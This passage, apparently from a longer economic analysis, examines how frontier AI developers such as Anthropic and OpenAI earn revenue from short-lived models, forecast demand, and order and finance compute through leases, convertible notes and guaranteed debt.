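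A model can keep earning money after it has a successor. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) lists how companies divided their spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, based on billing data from the credit card company Ramp. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which both had successors by then, received 8.3% and 6.9% of the spending, while Opus 4.8 received 28.0%. Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, received only 8.0%, and Willison thought its high price had made it less popular. A much more expensive model may therefore not earn proportionately more.

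When customers do move to a new model, they often stay with the same developer. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Demirer and colleagues compared the use of leading models in the 20 days before and after. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of 3.7 Sonnet rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The launch of Claude 4 Sonnet had a similar effect, although many customers continued to use version 3.7. In both cases Anthropic shortened the life of its own model but kept the customers.

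Businesses also tend to rely on one model at a time. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most firms that used several models still used one for more than 90% of their work. Demirer and colleagues took this as a sign that firms were experimenting with other models rather than dividing their work among them.

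Anthropic's existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%, according to the research firm Sacra. Before the company's filing, PitchBook had conservatively estimated retention at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%. Retention this high suggests that a developer can keep a customer through several short-lived models. It does not show that customers are locked in, because a company greatly expanding its use of AI could increase its spending with several developers at once.

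Over longer periods, customers move between developers. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic peaked at 50% in early 2025, but by midyear Google led with just over 40%. In late August xAI took a large share from both with Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing code. A comparison of the 20 days before and after a launch would miss slower changes like these. But OpenRouter's users probably switch more freely than other customers, since they are mostly app developers and startups, and the service is designed to make switching easy.

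A strong rival model can slow a developer's growth even if few existing customers leave. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed Anthropic's weaker growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users' dislike of its recent Opus models and to an impressive OpenAI model, Astra. He also mentioned claims that demand is seasonally weak in that quarter, so it is uncertain how much Astra contributed.

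How long a model lasts before it is replaced therefore depends on rivals' spending as well as on the model itself. If every developer stopped training at once, existing models would keep their place and could go on earning for years, but a developer that stopped alone would give its rivals time to overtake it.

### Price cuts, open-weight models and copying

The price of a given level of AI capability falls extremely fast. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at each level of the benchmark index and found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, or a factor of about 32 each year.

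Developers have not cut the prices of their own leading models nearly as much. Most closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, stay at their launch price while they are on sale. Their successors often launch at a similar price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did. The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid also stayed fairly stable during 2025, because they moved to better models as these appeared. A developer can thus hold its price only by replacing the model, because customers could soon buy the old model's performance elsewhere for a small fraction of the price.

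Developers sometimes cut prices when they release a new version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the base price of Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text) but reduced some other usage costs. Customers therefore got a better model and, in some cases, a smaller bill.

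According to Anthropic's filing, as Nolan reported, price reductions in new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, though revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. If customers had used the models just as much at the old prices, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher. That is a small loss for a company growing so quickly, but it reduces gross profit by the same amount, because a discount does not lower the cost of running the model.

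Lower prices might pay for themselves if customers used the models much more in response. Demirer and colleagues found only limited evidence of this. When a company hosting a model cut its price by 1%, use of its service rose by about 1.1%, so its revenue barely changed but it had more requests to serve. Part of that increase came from customers of other companies hosting the same model, so a price cut across the market should raise use by less. These are short-run estimates, and firms may respond more strongly once they have had time to find new uses for AI.

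The cheapest competition comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run the models. Several companies can offer the same model and compete on price, without having to recover its training cost. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. If an open model matches a closed one six months after the closed model's release, as *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* supposes, the closed model's developer may have only six months to charge a premium. At the rate it was earning, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn back its cost.

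So far, however, most customers have stayed with closed models even when open models score as well on benchmarks. Open models' share of OpenRouter traffic rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Their share of spending must have been much smaller. If they cost a tenth as much per token as closed models, a 25% share of traffic would be about 3% of spending, and a 45% share about 8%. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss important differences in quality, and that customers may worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand.

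Customers' needs also vary. On OpenRouter, people who write code choose models much closer to the frontier than people who translate text do. A frontier developer can therefore lose simple work to cheap models long before it loses its most demanding customers. Even so, pressure on prices may be growing. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating", and that some open models were just as good (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). He is only one customer, but an early Anthropic investor also told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude.

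Rivals can catch up faster through distillation, which means sending a leading model many requests and training their own model to imitate its answers. This lets them copy some of the results of the leader's research without paying for the research. If the copy is good enough, it shortens the leader's time in the lead and limits what the leader can charge.

The trade publication Forkast reported in 2026 that Anthropic had strengthened its measures against distillation, for example by stopping new accounts from manually editing the earlier context of a conversation. These measures can only delay copying, because a follower would train on the same answers that Anthropic sells to its customers. Anthropic had also given business customers free privacy features, such as control over where their data is stored, which Forkast expected to make it harder for regulated companies to leave. Those features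 may help Anthropic keep customers even after a rival has matched its model.

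## Forecasting revenue and buying compute in advance

Before a developer pays to train a frontier model, it has to predict how much the model will improve with more training compute and how much customers will pay for the improvement. Researchers can predict the improvement fairly well, but they have no comparable method for predicting revenue.

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that scaling laws reduce the risk of investing in large models. A scaling law relates a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, to the resources that go into training it. With training compute C, the usual form is:

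Loss = a ÷ Cᵇ

A developer trains several small models, uses them to estimate a and b, and extends the curve to the budget it is considering. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put b at about 0.05 in 2020, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Cottier used the same reasoning to call returns on investment highly predictable.

But this predictable return is an improvement in average performance, while customers pay for particular abilities. Ganguli and colleagues stressed that these can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, 80%. A developer that had seen only the small versions could have forecast the full model's loss, but not its ability to add.

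Amodei is also much more certain about when the technology will arrive than about when the revenue will. He told Patel that he was 90% confident of having a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and his hunch was that it would take one or two. He means AI that matches the best human experts at most intellectual work. He was less certain how long trillions of dollars of revenue would take to follow. He thought it could take one or two years, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. A large company has to get legal approval, pass security checks and change how its staff work before it can use a new model. Startups therefore adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months before a large food distributor would.

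Patel called this explanation "cope". He thinks a business should find it easier to take on an AI than a new employee, because the AI can read all the company's documents in minutes and the business can copy one that has proved itself. He suspects that the models still lack important abilities if employers are slow to buy them, since employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year. If Patel is right, revenue will come quickly once the models are good enough, and a developer mainly has to predict capability, whereas if Amodei is right, it also has to predict how fast its customers will change.

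### The revenue record

According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. A forecaster who expected revenue to keep growing three- or fourfold a year would have predicted $62 billion to $76 billion by August. The actual figure was about 40% to 70% higher.

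Forecasting each company separately would have been harder still. Anthropic grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July, while OpenAI only about doubled, to just over $40 billion. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). A developer buys compute for its own customers, so it has to predict its share of the market as well as the market's size.

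You and Bye suggest one reason for the surge: coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely on their own, may have become good enough for widespread use around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue surged in a similar way after it launched ChatGPT, growing more than tenfold in 2023 before slowing to threefold growth in 2024. If revenue comes in bursts like these, a developer needs to know when the next one will start, which a scaling law cannot predict.

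These bursts also partly support Patel's view, since customers spent heavily within months of a model becoming useful to them. But programmers are unusually quick to try new software, and other professions may fit Amodei's description better.

Even the companies' current revenue is hard to establish. In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the correct figure, $50 billion. OpenAI had calculated the higher figure by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. For some of these sales, OpenAI counts only its own share.

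The $105 billion total therefore adds figures calculated by different methods. If the ratio between OpenAI's two figures was the same in August, OpenAI's $40 billion would be $56 billion by Anthropic's method, and the total would be about $121 billion.

How a developer counts revenue should not affect what it is willing to pay for a model. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, and the developer spends $40 on inference. Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and a margin of 40%. The other method gives revenue of $80 and a margin of 50%. Gross profit is $40 in both cases. But an outsider who multiplies one company's revenue by the other's margin will get the wrong gross profit.

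### How much revenue the industry needs

Amodei predicts that AI revenue will reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In his slow scenario, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and takes two more years to reach trillions. All generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code, was already earning nearly $200 billion a year by August 2026, according to an estimate by the research firm Exponential View cited by You and Bye. That is close to the slow scenario's level for 2028. Revenue would have to double every year to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029.

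OpenAI and Anthropic together have grown faster than that in every year since 2023, so the prediction looks more reasonable now than when Amodei made it. But it still requires a tenfold increase from a much larger base. You and Bye calculate that at threefold annual growth, frontier AI would be as large as today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

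Sceptics have asked how much revenue would justify the investment. In June 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published *AI's $600B Question*. He expected Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to reach a yearly rate of $150 billion by the end of 2024. He doubled this to cover other data-centre costs, such as buildings and power, and doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. The industry would therefore need $600 billion of revenue. Cahn estimated that it would make only about $100 billion, even with generous guesses about the large technology companies' sales.

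Revenue has since reached about twice Cahn's generous guess, but investment has grown too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* puts AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year. Applying his second doubling gives required revenue of about $1.4 trillion. By his method, the gap between required and actual revenue has grown from $500 billion to about $1.2 trillion.

The method exaggerates the gap in a growing industry because it compares a whole year's investment with one year's revenue, although the equipment earns money for several years. Suppose investment doubles every year and companies spread its cost evenly over five years. The current year's cost would then be only 39% of that year's investment, and required revenue would be about $540 billion, still nearly three times what the market earns. Some of the equipment also supports products outside Exponential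 View's estimate, such as advertising, so the true gap is probably smaller.

Cahn was right that revenue was far behind investment, and it still is. But anyone who took his figures as evidence that customers would not come was wrong.

In September 2025, the consulting firm Bain & Company similarly estimated that the industry would need to invest about $500 billion a year in data centres to meet demand in 2030. Since a healthy cloud business invests about a quarter of its revenue, this would require $2 trillion of revenue a year. Bain expected the industry to fall $800 billion short, even if businesses spent what they saved through AI on more computing.

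It is too early to judge the shortfall, but Bain's figure for investment already looks low, since the cloud companies are spending more than that in 2026. Revenue would have to multiply by about 1.6 each year from its 2026 level to reach the $1.2 trillion that Bain considered available, and by 1.8 to reach $2 trillion, both well below recent growth. Bain and Amodei have nearly the same revenue in mind for the end of the decade, but Bain doubts that customers will pay that much, while Amodei can hardly imagine that they won't.

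### Ordering compute before the demand exists

Developers need good revenue forecasts because they can't buy compute as customers arrive. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes one or two years. The data centre's owner has to pay for the land, power and chips before it earns anything, so it wants a customer that will commit for several years. The developer is therefore betting on what its revenue will be in one or two years, and on that revenue lasting.

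Amodei illustrated the danger with Anthropic's own growth. The company began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualised revenue, having grown tenfold in each of the two previous years. At the same rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. If it grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $50 billion and then $250 billion. A forecast of tenfold growth would then be double the actual revenue after one year and four times the actual revenue after two. Forecasting mistakes therefore become much more expensive when companies have to order compute further in advance.

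Amodei said Anthropic would go bankrupt, even with annual revenue of $800 billion, if it trusted the tenfold forecast and ordered $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. With revenue of $250 billion, its annual compute bill would be four times its revenue.

This example is extreme because the company commits all of its expected revenue to compute. By Amodei's ratio, $1 of compute for serving customers supports $3 of revenue, so a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue needs only about $333 billion of compute to serve them. If it spent the same amount on compute for research, its total bill would be $667 billion. With $800 billion of revenue, it could pay that bill and have $133 billion left for staff and other costs. With $250 billion, it would lose more than $400 billion a year. A modest forecasting error therefore need not ruin a careful company, but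 planning for tenfold growth and getting fivefold would.

Even the tenfold forecast was too low for the first seven months of 2026. It implied annualised revenue of about $38 billion at the end of July, but Anthropic's was reportedly $65 billion. Growth then slowed sharply. The July figure amounts to $5.4 billion a month, and revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month over the third quarter, so revenue in August and September can't have been much higher than in July. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

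### How much to buy

Operations researchers have a standard rule for deciding how much stock to order before demand is known. They call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order the day's papers in the morning and cannot return the ones left over. A developer can use the same rule to buy compute. An extra dollar spent on compute brings in $3 if there are enough customers to use it, and nothing if there are not. The developer should therefore keep buying as long as the chance of using the extra compute is more than one in three. This means buying enough to meet demand up to the 67th percentile of its forecast.

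How much compute a developer should buy depends on how much revenue each dollar of compute supports. At $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, the developer should buy enough for the 50th percentile of its revenue forecast, and at $4, enough for the 75th. A company with low margins should therefore buy more cautiously.

The rule maximises average profit, which is a poor goal for a company that might not survive a bad year. The table applies it to Amodei's example. It assumes that demand at the end of 2027 follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of demand) with a median of $500 billion a year, a 10% chance of being below $250 billion and a 10% chance of being above $1 trillion. The company spends $100 billion on research compute in every case. The table's figures are in billions of dollars a year, and profit is before staff and other costs.

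| Plan | Sales it can serve | Compute bill | Profit if demand is 250 | Profit if demand is 500 | Profit if demand is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for fivefold growth | 250 | 183 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Buy as much as fivefold growth can pay for | 450 | 250 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Buy for the 67th percentile | 631 | 310 | −60 | 190 | 321 |
| Buy for tenfold growth | 1,000 | 433 | −183 | 67 | 567 |

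Buying for the 67th percentile of demand gives the best average result, but the company loses $60 billion a year if growth is only fivefold. If it cannot raise that money, it should choose the plan that breaks even at $250 billion, which means buying for about the 42nd percentile. Buying less gives up almost no profit if demand is near the median, but $121 billion if growth is tenfold.

Amodei described a similar policy at a conference in December 2025. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay its bills, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A company with this policy can safely buy more compute than it needs to serve the 10th percentile of demand, because each dollar of revenue pays for enough compute to serve several dollars of sales. By the newsvendor rule, it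 would buy only enough for the 10th percentile only if each unsold dollar of compute cost it $18.

Unlike a newspaper seller, a developer can use what it doesn't sell, because spare compute can go to research. Amodei told Patel that a company chooses its total compute first, and demand then determines how much is left for research. If research makes a spare dollar of compute worth 50 cents, the developer should raise its purchase from the 67th to the 80th percentile.

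When demand is higher than expected, the developer can take compute away from research or rent more at short notice. If it can rent more, it should order less in advance, because running short costs it only the difference in price. If short-term compute costs 50% more than compute under a long contract, the developer should order enough for the 33rd percentile of forecast demand. If short-term compute costs twice as much, it should order enough for the 50th. But this works only if someone has spare chips to rent, which is least likely when the whole industry has underestimated demand.

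### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's filings for its share listing show how its caution worked out. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16,956 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company attributed the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

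The short-term purchases were about half of Anthropic's nearly $10 billion compute bill, so the company had ordered far too little in advance for the demand it met. Anthropic hasn't published how much more it paid for short-term compute, but a premium of just 13% over the long-contract price would account for the entire operating loss. The purchases were probably still worthwhile, because even at double the normal price, $5 billion would buy $2.5 billion worth of ordinary compute, which could support $7.5 billion of revenue by Amodei's ratio.

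The shortage also affected Anthropic's paying users, who ran into usage limits and outages, Axios reported. When Anthropic restricted use at busy times, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Anthropic also scheduled training around the hours of heaviest use. Amodei had signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute. This caution may have helped OpenAI win customers in the third quarter, though OpenAI's better models and price cuts could explain the change equally well.

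Amodei had told Patel that a developer makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates demand. Anthropic's second quarter fits this well. The company had told investors to expect profits from 2028, but revenue more than doubled in three months and it made an operating profit two years early. In the third quarter, demand again exceeded what its advance orders could serve, but it made a loss. Amodei's account leaves out the cost of making up a shortage at short notice.

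Anthropic's operating loss is a better guide to its business than its much larger net loss. The net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, but $94 billion of the loss was an accounting charge related to financing, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The charge used no cash and mostly reflects the rising value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares. The company's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, at $3.9 billion, as Mowshowitz noted.

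### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has now ordered much more compute in advance. In a filing on 2 November, it reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes reported that an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. The payments run until 2045, so the total is a poor measure of what Anthropic owes in any one year.

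| Period | Commitments, US$ billions | Average per year, US$ billions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Anthropic will no doubt sign more contracts, so these figures are a minimum for its future spending. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, it would not quite cover the first year's commitments, even before Anthropic paid its staff. The company could survive such a year with the money it has available. Nolan reported that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that its share listing in November raised another $81.3 billion. But from October 2027, it will need about 1.7 times its current revenue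 just to pay for the compute it has already ordered.

Anthropic's compute commitments are modest compared with Amodei's forecast of tenfold growth. If half of the first year's $70.7 billion went on serving customers, it would support about $106 billion of revenue. That is somewhat more than the $83 billion that fivefold growth from the start of 2026 would bring in over the same twelve months, but far less than the $220 billion from tenfold growth. Amodei similarly told Patel that the company had bought enough to benefit from strong growth but would not be able to serve a full tenfold increase.

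Anthropic cannot easily reduce these orders. Whether or not it uses the capacity, it has to pay Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so a late data centre delays its payments but also leaves it with less to sell. It can end the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it (AIStockWire, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI*, 2026). Its contracts for another $218 billion allow it to cancel part of the order.

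Most of Anthropic's revenue, however, comes from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. As of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales, roughly 15% of what Anthropic has to pay in the year from October. The company has been offering lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. This reduces its margin but makes its revenue more predictable, so it can order more compute without risking bankruptcy.

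### OpenAI's larger purchases

OpenAI made its largest commitments earlier, when it had much less revenue. In October 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and it has also signed a contract worth about $300 billion with the cloud company Oracle. Its annualised revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, so the Microsoft commitment alone was about 19 times as large. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Both totals count contracts of uncertain final size at their maximum value, and the Anthropic total is lower than the company's own figure.

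OpenAI has kept raising its planned spending on compute. It told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion, and by July it projected $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The two July figures may not cover the same costs, but even the lower one is about a quarter higher than the February figure. The presentation also projected that the company would use up $278 billion of cash, less than it had previously expected, so OpenAI must have raised its revenue forecast, cut other costs or postponed some payments.

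OpenAI's latest accounts look much worse than Anthropic's:

| Third quarter of 2026, US$ billions | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating result | −10.9 | about +2.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The adjusted results leave out some costs, including pay in shares, which was another $2.6 billion at OpenAI, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's method of counting revenue makes its margin look only somewhat worse than Anthropic's method would. If Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's quarterly revenue by 40%, as it did OpenAI's annualised revenue in September, the margin would be about −78% and the loss would still be $10.9 billion.

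By Amodei's account, a loss like this means OpenAI overestimated demand and has more compute than its paying customers need. But OpenAI also serves a very large number of free users, and it may have chosen to spend heavily on research. Its financial statements do not show which of these explains the loss.

The early purchases may yet pay off. OpenAI had the capacity to offer higher usage limits and lower prices when Anthropic was short of compute, and in the third quarter its business sales doubled. Its adjusted operating loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 for each dollar of revenue. The total loss still grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion.

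OpenAI's risk also depends on whether it can cancel its commitments, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of them. If OpenAI can cancel cheaply, it can reserve room to expand without having to pay for everything it ordered, and the newsvendor rule would justify very large orders. If it can't, its revenue must grow fast enough to cover the payments as they fall due, or investors must cover the difference.

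## Who lends and invests before the revenue arrives

An actor can spend only what it can raise or divert to train a frontier model. In November 2025, Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue and was losing money, yet it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. It could do so because investors would pay for most of the chips and buildings and Anthropic would rent them.

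Renting spreads the price of chips over several years. If a set of chips costs $34.5 billion, lenders charge 6% interest, and the developer repays them in equal yearly payments over five years, each payment is about $8.2 billion. That would have taken nearly all of Anthropic's annual revenue at its November 2025 rate, but it is about 12% of the $68 billion a year that the company was earning by the third quarter of 2026. The payments begin when the chips arrive, so lenders have to judge whether the developer's revenue will grow in time to afford them.

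### Forms of financing

Developers combine several kinds of financing, which differ mainly in who loses money if the developer fails.

| Form | What the developer gets | What the other side gets | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Cash it never has to repay | Part of the company | Shareholders come last and may lose everything |
| Convertible note | A loan | Interest, and a right to swap the loan for shares | Holders who have not converted can claim repayment as creditors |
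| Lease | Use of someone else's chips or buildings | Rent | The owner takes the equipment back |
| Project debt | New capacity to rent | Interest, which the rent pays for | Lenders can seize that project's assets |
| Supplier guarantee | Larger or cheaper loans | More sales for the supplier | The supplier covers part of the lenders' loss |

Equity suits research best, because a failed experiment leaves nothing that a lender could seize and sell. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). CBS News reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June, but Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company. The shares ended their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*,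 2026). At that price the same shares would have raised about $14 billion more, so Anthropic had not exhausted investors' interest.

Convertible notes let an investor start as a lender and become a shareholder later. Amazon bought $8.0 billion of them from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and they are now converting into non-voting shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

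Broadcom, which develops AI chips with Google, has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explained that Anthropic pays part of its chip rent with the notes and can never draw the money in cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years unless Anthropic repaid it or the holder converted it. The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to a five-year chip lease, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

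Some of Anthropic's other backers pay in stages. Rijo reported that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets and that Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Funding that depends on revenue targets helps a developer grow faster in a good year but gives it little protection in a bad one.

### The case of Anthropic's chips and data centres

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue surged, so they were relying largely on forecast revenue.

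The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only to own the chips, borrows from investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the amount they have lent never gets far ahead of the equipment they could seize. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

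The debt has three parts, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount, US$ billions | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | 6.0 | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2, senior | 24.0 | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The proceeds go to the senior lenders first, and Broadcom covers any shortfall in what they are owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic defaulted after the lenders had paid out the full $34.5 billion but before it had repaid any, and the chips sold for $20 billion. The senior lenders would recover their full $30 billion, including $10 billion from Broadcom, and the junior lenders would get nothing. If the chips sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the junior lenders would recover $2 billion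 of their $4.5 billion.

The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At each site a separate project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Lenders committed this money before construction began. Google has promised to cover part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

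At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack has a ten-year lease that starts on each building when it is ready. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Lenders still charge 7.75% on the project's $3.2 billion of debt, a rate Epoch AI attributes to possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. The length of the lease may also raise the rate, since these lenders depend on demand for AI computing for twice as long as those who paid for the chips.

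### What the interest rates show about lenders' confidence

The junior lenders accepted 8.5% interest with no guarantee, which suggests that they expected Anthropic to pay. If they wanted to earn an average of 5.75% after losses and assumed they would lose everything in a default, the extra interest would compensate them for a 2.5% chance of default each year, or about 12% over five years. If they expected to recover half their money, it would compensate them for a chance of about 5% a year, or 23% over five years. Lenders usually want something extra for taking a risk, so these lenders probably thought default was less likely than these figures imply.

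Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of the 2.75-percentage-point gap between the A2 and B rates. A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders, so A2 would be safer and pay less interest even without the guarantee. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper limit on the guarantee's value to investors. On A2's $24 billion, that is at most $660 million a year.

This limit applies only if lenders would have supplied the same amount without the guarantee. They lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, but they might not have lent $34.5 billion that way. If they would have refused, the guarantee was worth far more to Anthropic than a lower interest rate, because without it the company would have had to do without most of the chips.

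The amount a developer can borrow probably matters more to it than the interest rate. Repaying $30 billion in equal payments over five years costs $7.1 billion a year at 5.75% and $7.6 billion at 8.5%, a difference of about 8%. At Amodei's ratio of $3 of revenue per dollar spent on inference, a developer with enough customers could easily pay the higher rate.

### Whether lenders will keep up

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for a plan that began when Anthropic was much smaller. Each deal's payment record also makes the next deal easier to assess. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another investment firm, intend the chip deal to be the first of a series supporting more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

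In October, three banks and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). This second deal is nearly twice as large as the first, from four months earlier. Broadcom again supports the senior part of the debt, but about $18 billion has no guarantee, compared with $4.5 billion in the first deal, so lenders were willing to risk much more on Anthropic itself.

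But the second deal nearly fell through. *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* (董, 2026) relayed reports that some banks considered leaving because the terms no longer paid them enough for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, kept them in by agreeing to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses over a final weekend. Many banks were still trying to sell earlier AI loans. Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a data centre in Kansas City, even after roughly doubling the yield.

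The banks have also not yet found final buyers for much of the new debt. They plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds as early as the first quarter of 2027. Because they promised a maximum rate on the loans, they will lose money if interest rates rise sharply before then. The October deal shows that banks will lend this much, but the bond sale will be a better test of whether pension funds and insurers will hold the debt for years.

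Epoch AI's conclusion also depends on a few suppliers continuing to offer guarantees. If 20 gigawatts cost as much per gigawatt as the first deal, lenders would have to provide up to $690 billion for chips alone. Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of that if it backed the same share as in the first deal. It would not owe all of this at once, since its exposure falls as customers pay their rent, but guarantees reduce how much a supplier can borrow itself. *创纪录AI芯片融资启动分销* (李, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P already counts Broadcom's guarantees as a form of debt, and that Moody's has warned they could reduce the company's financial flexibility.

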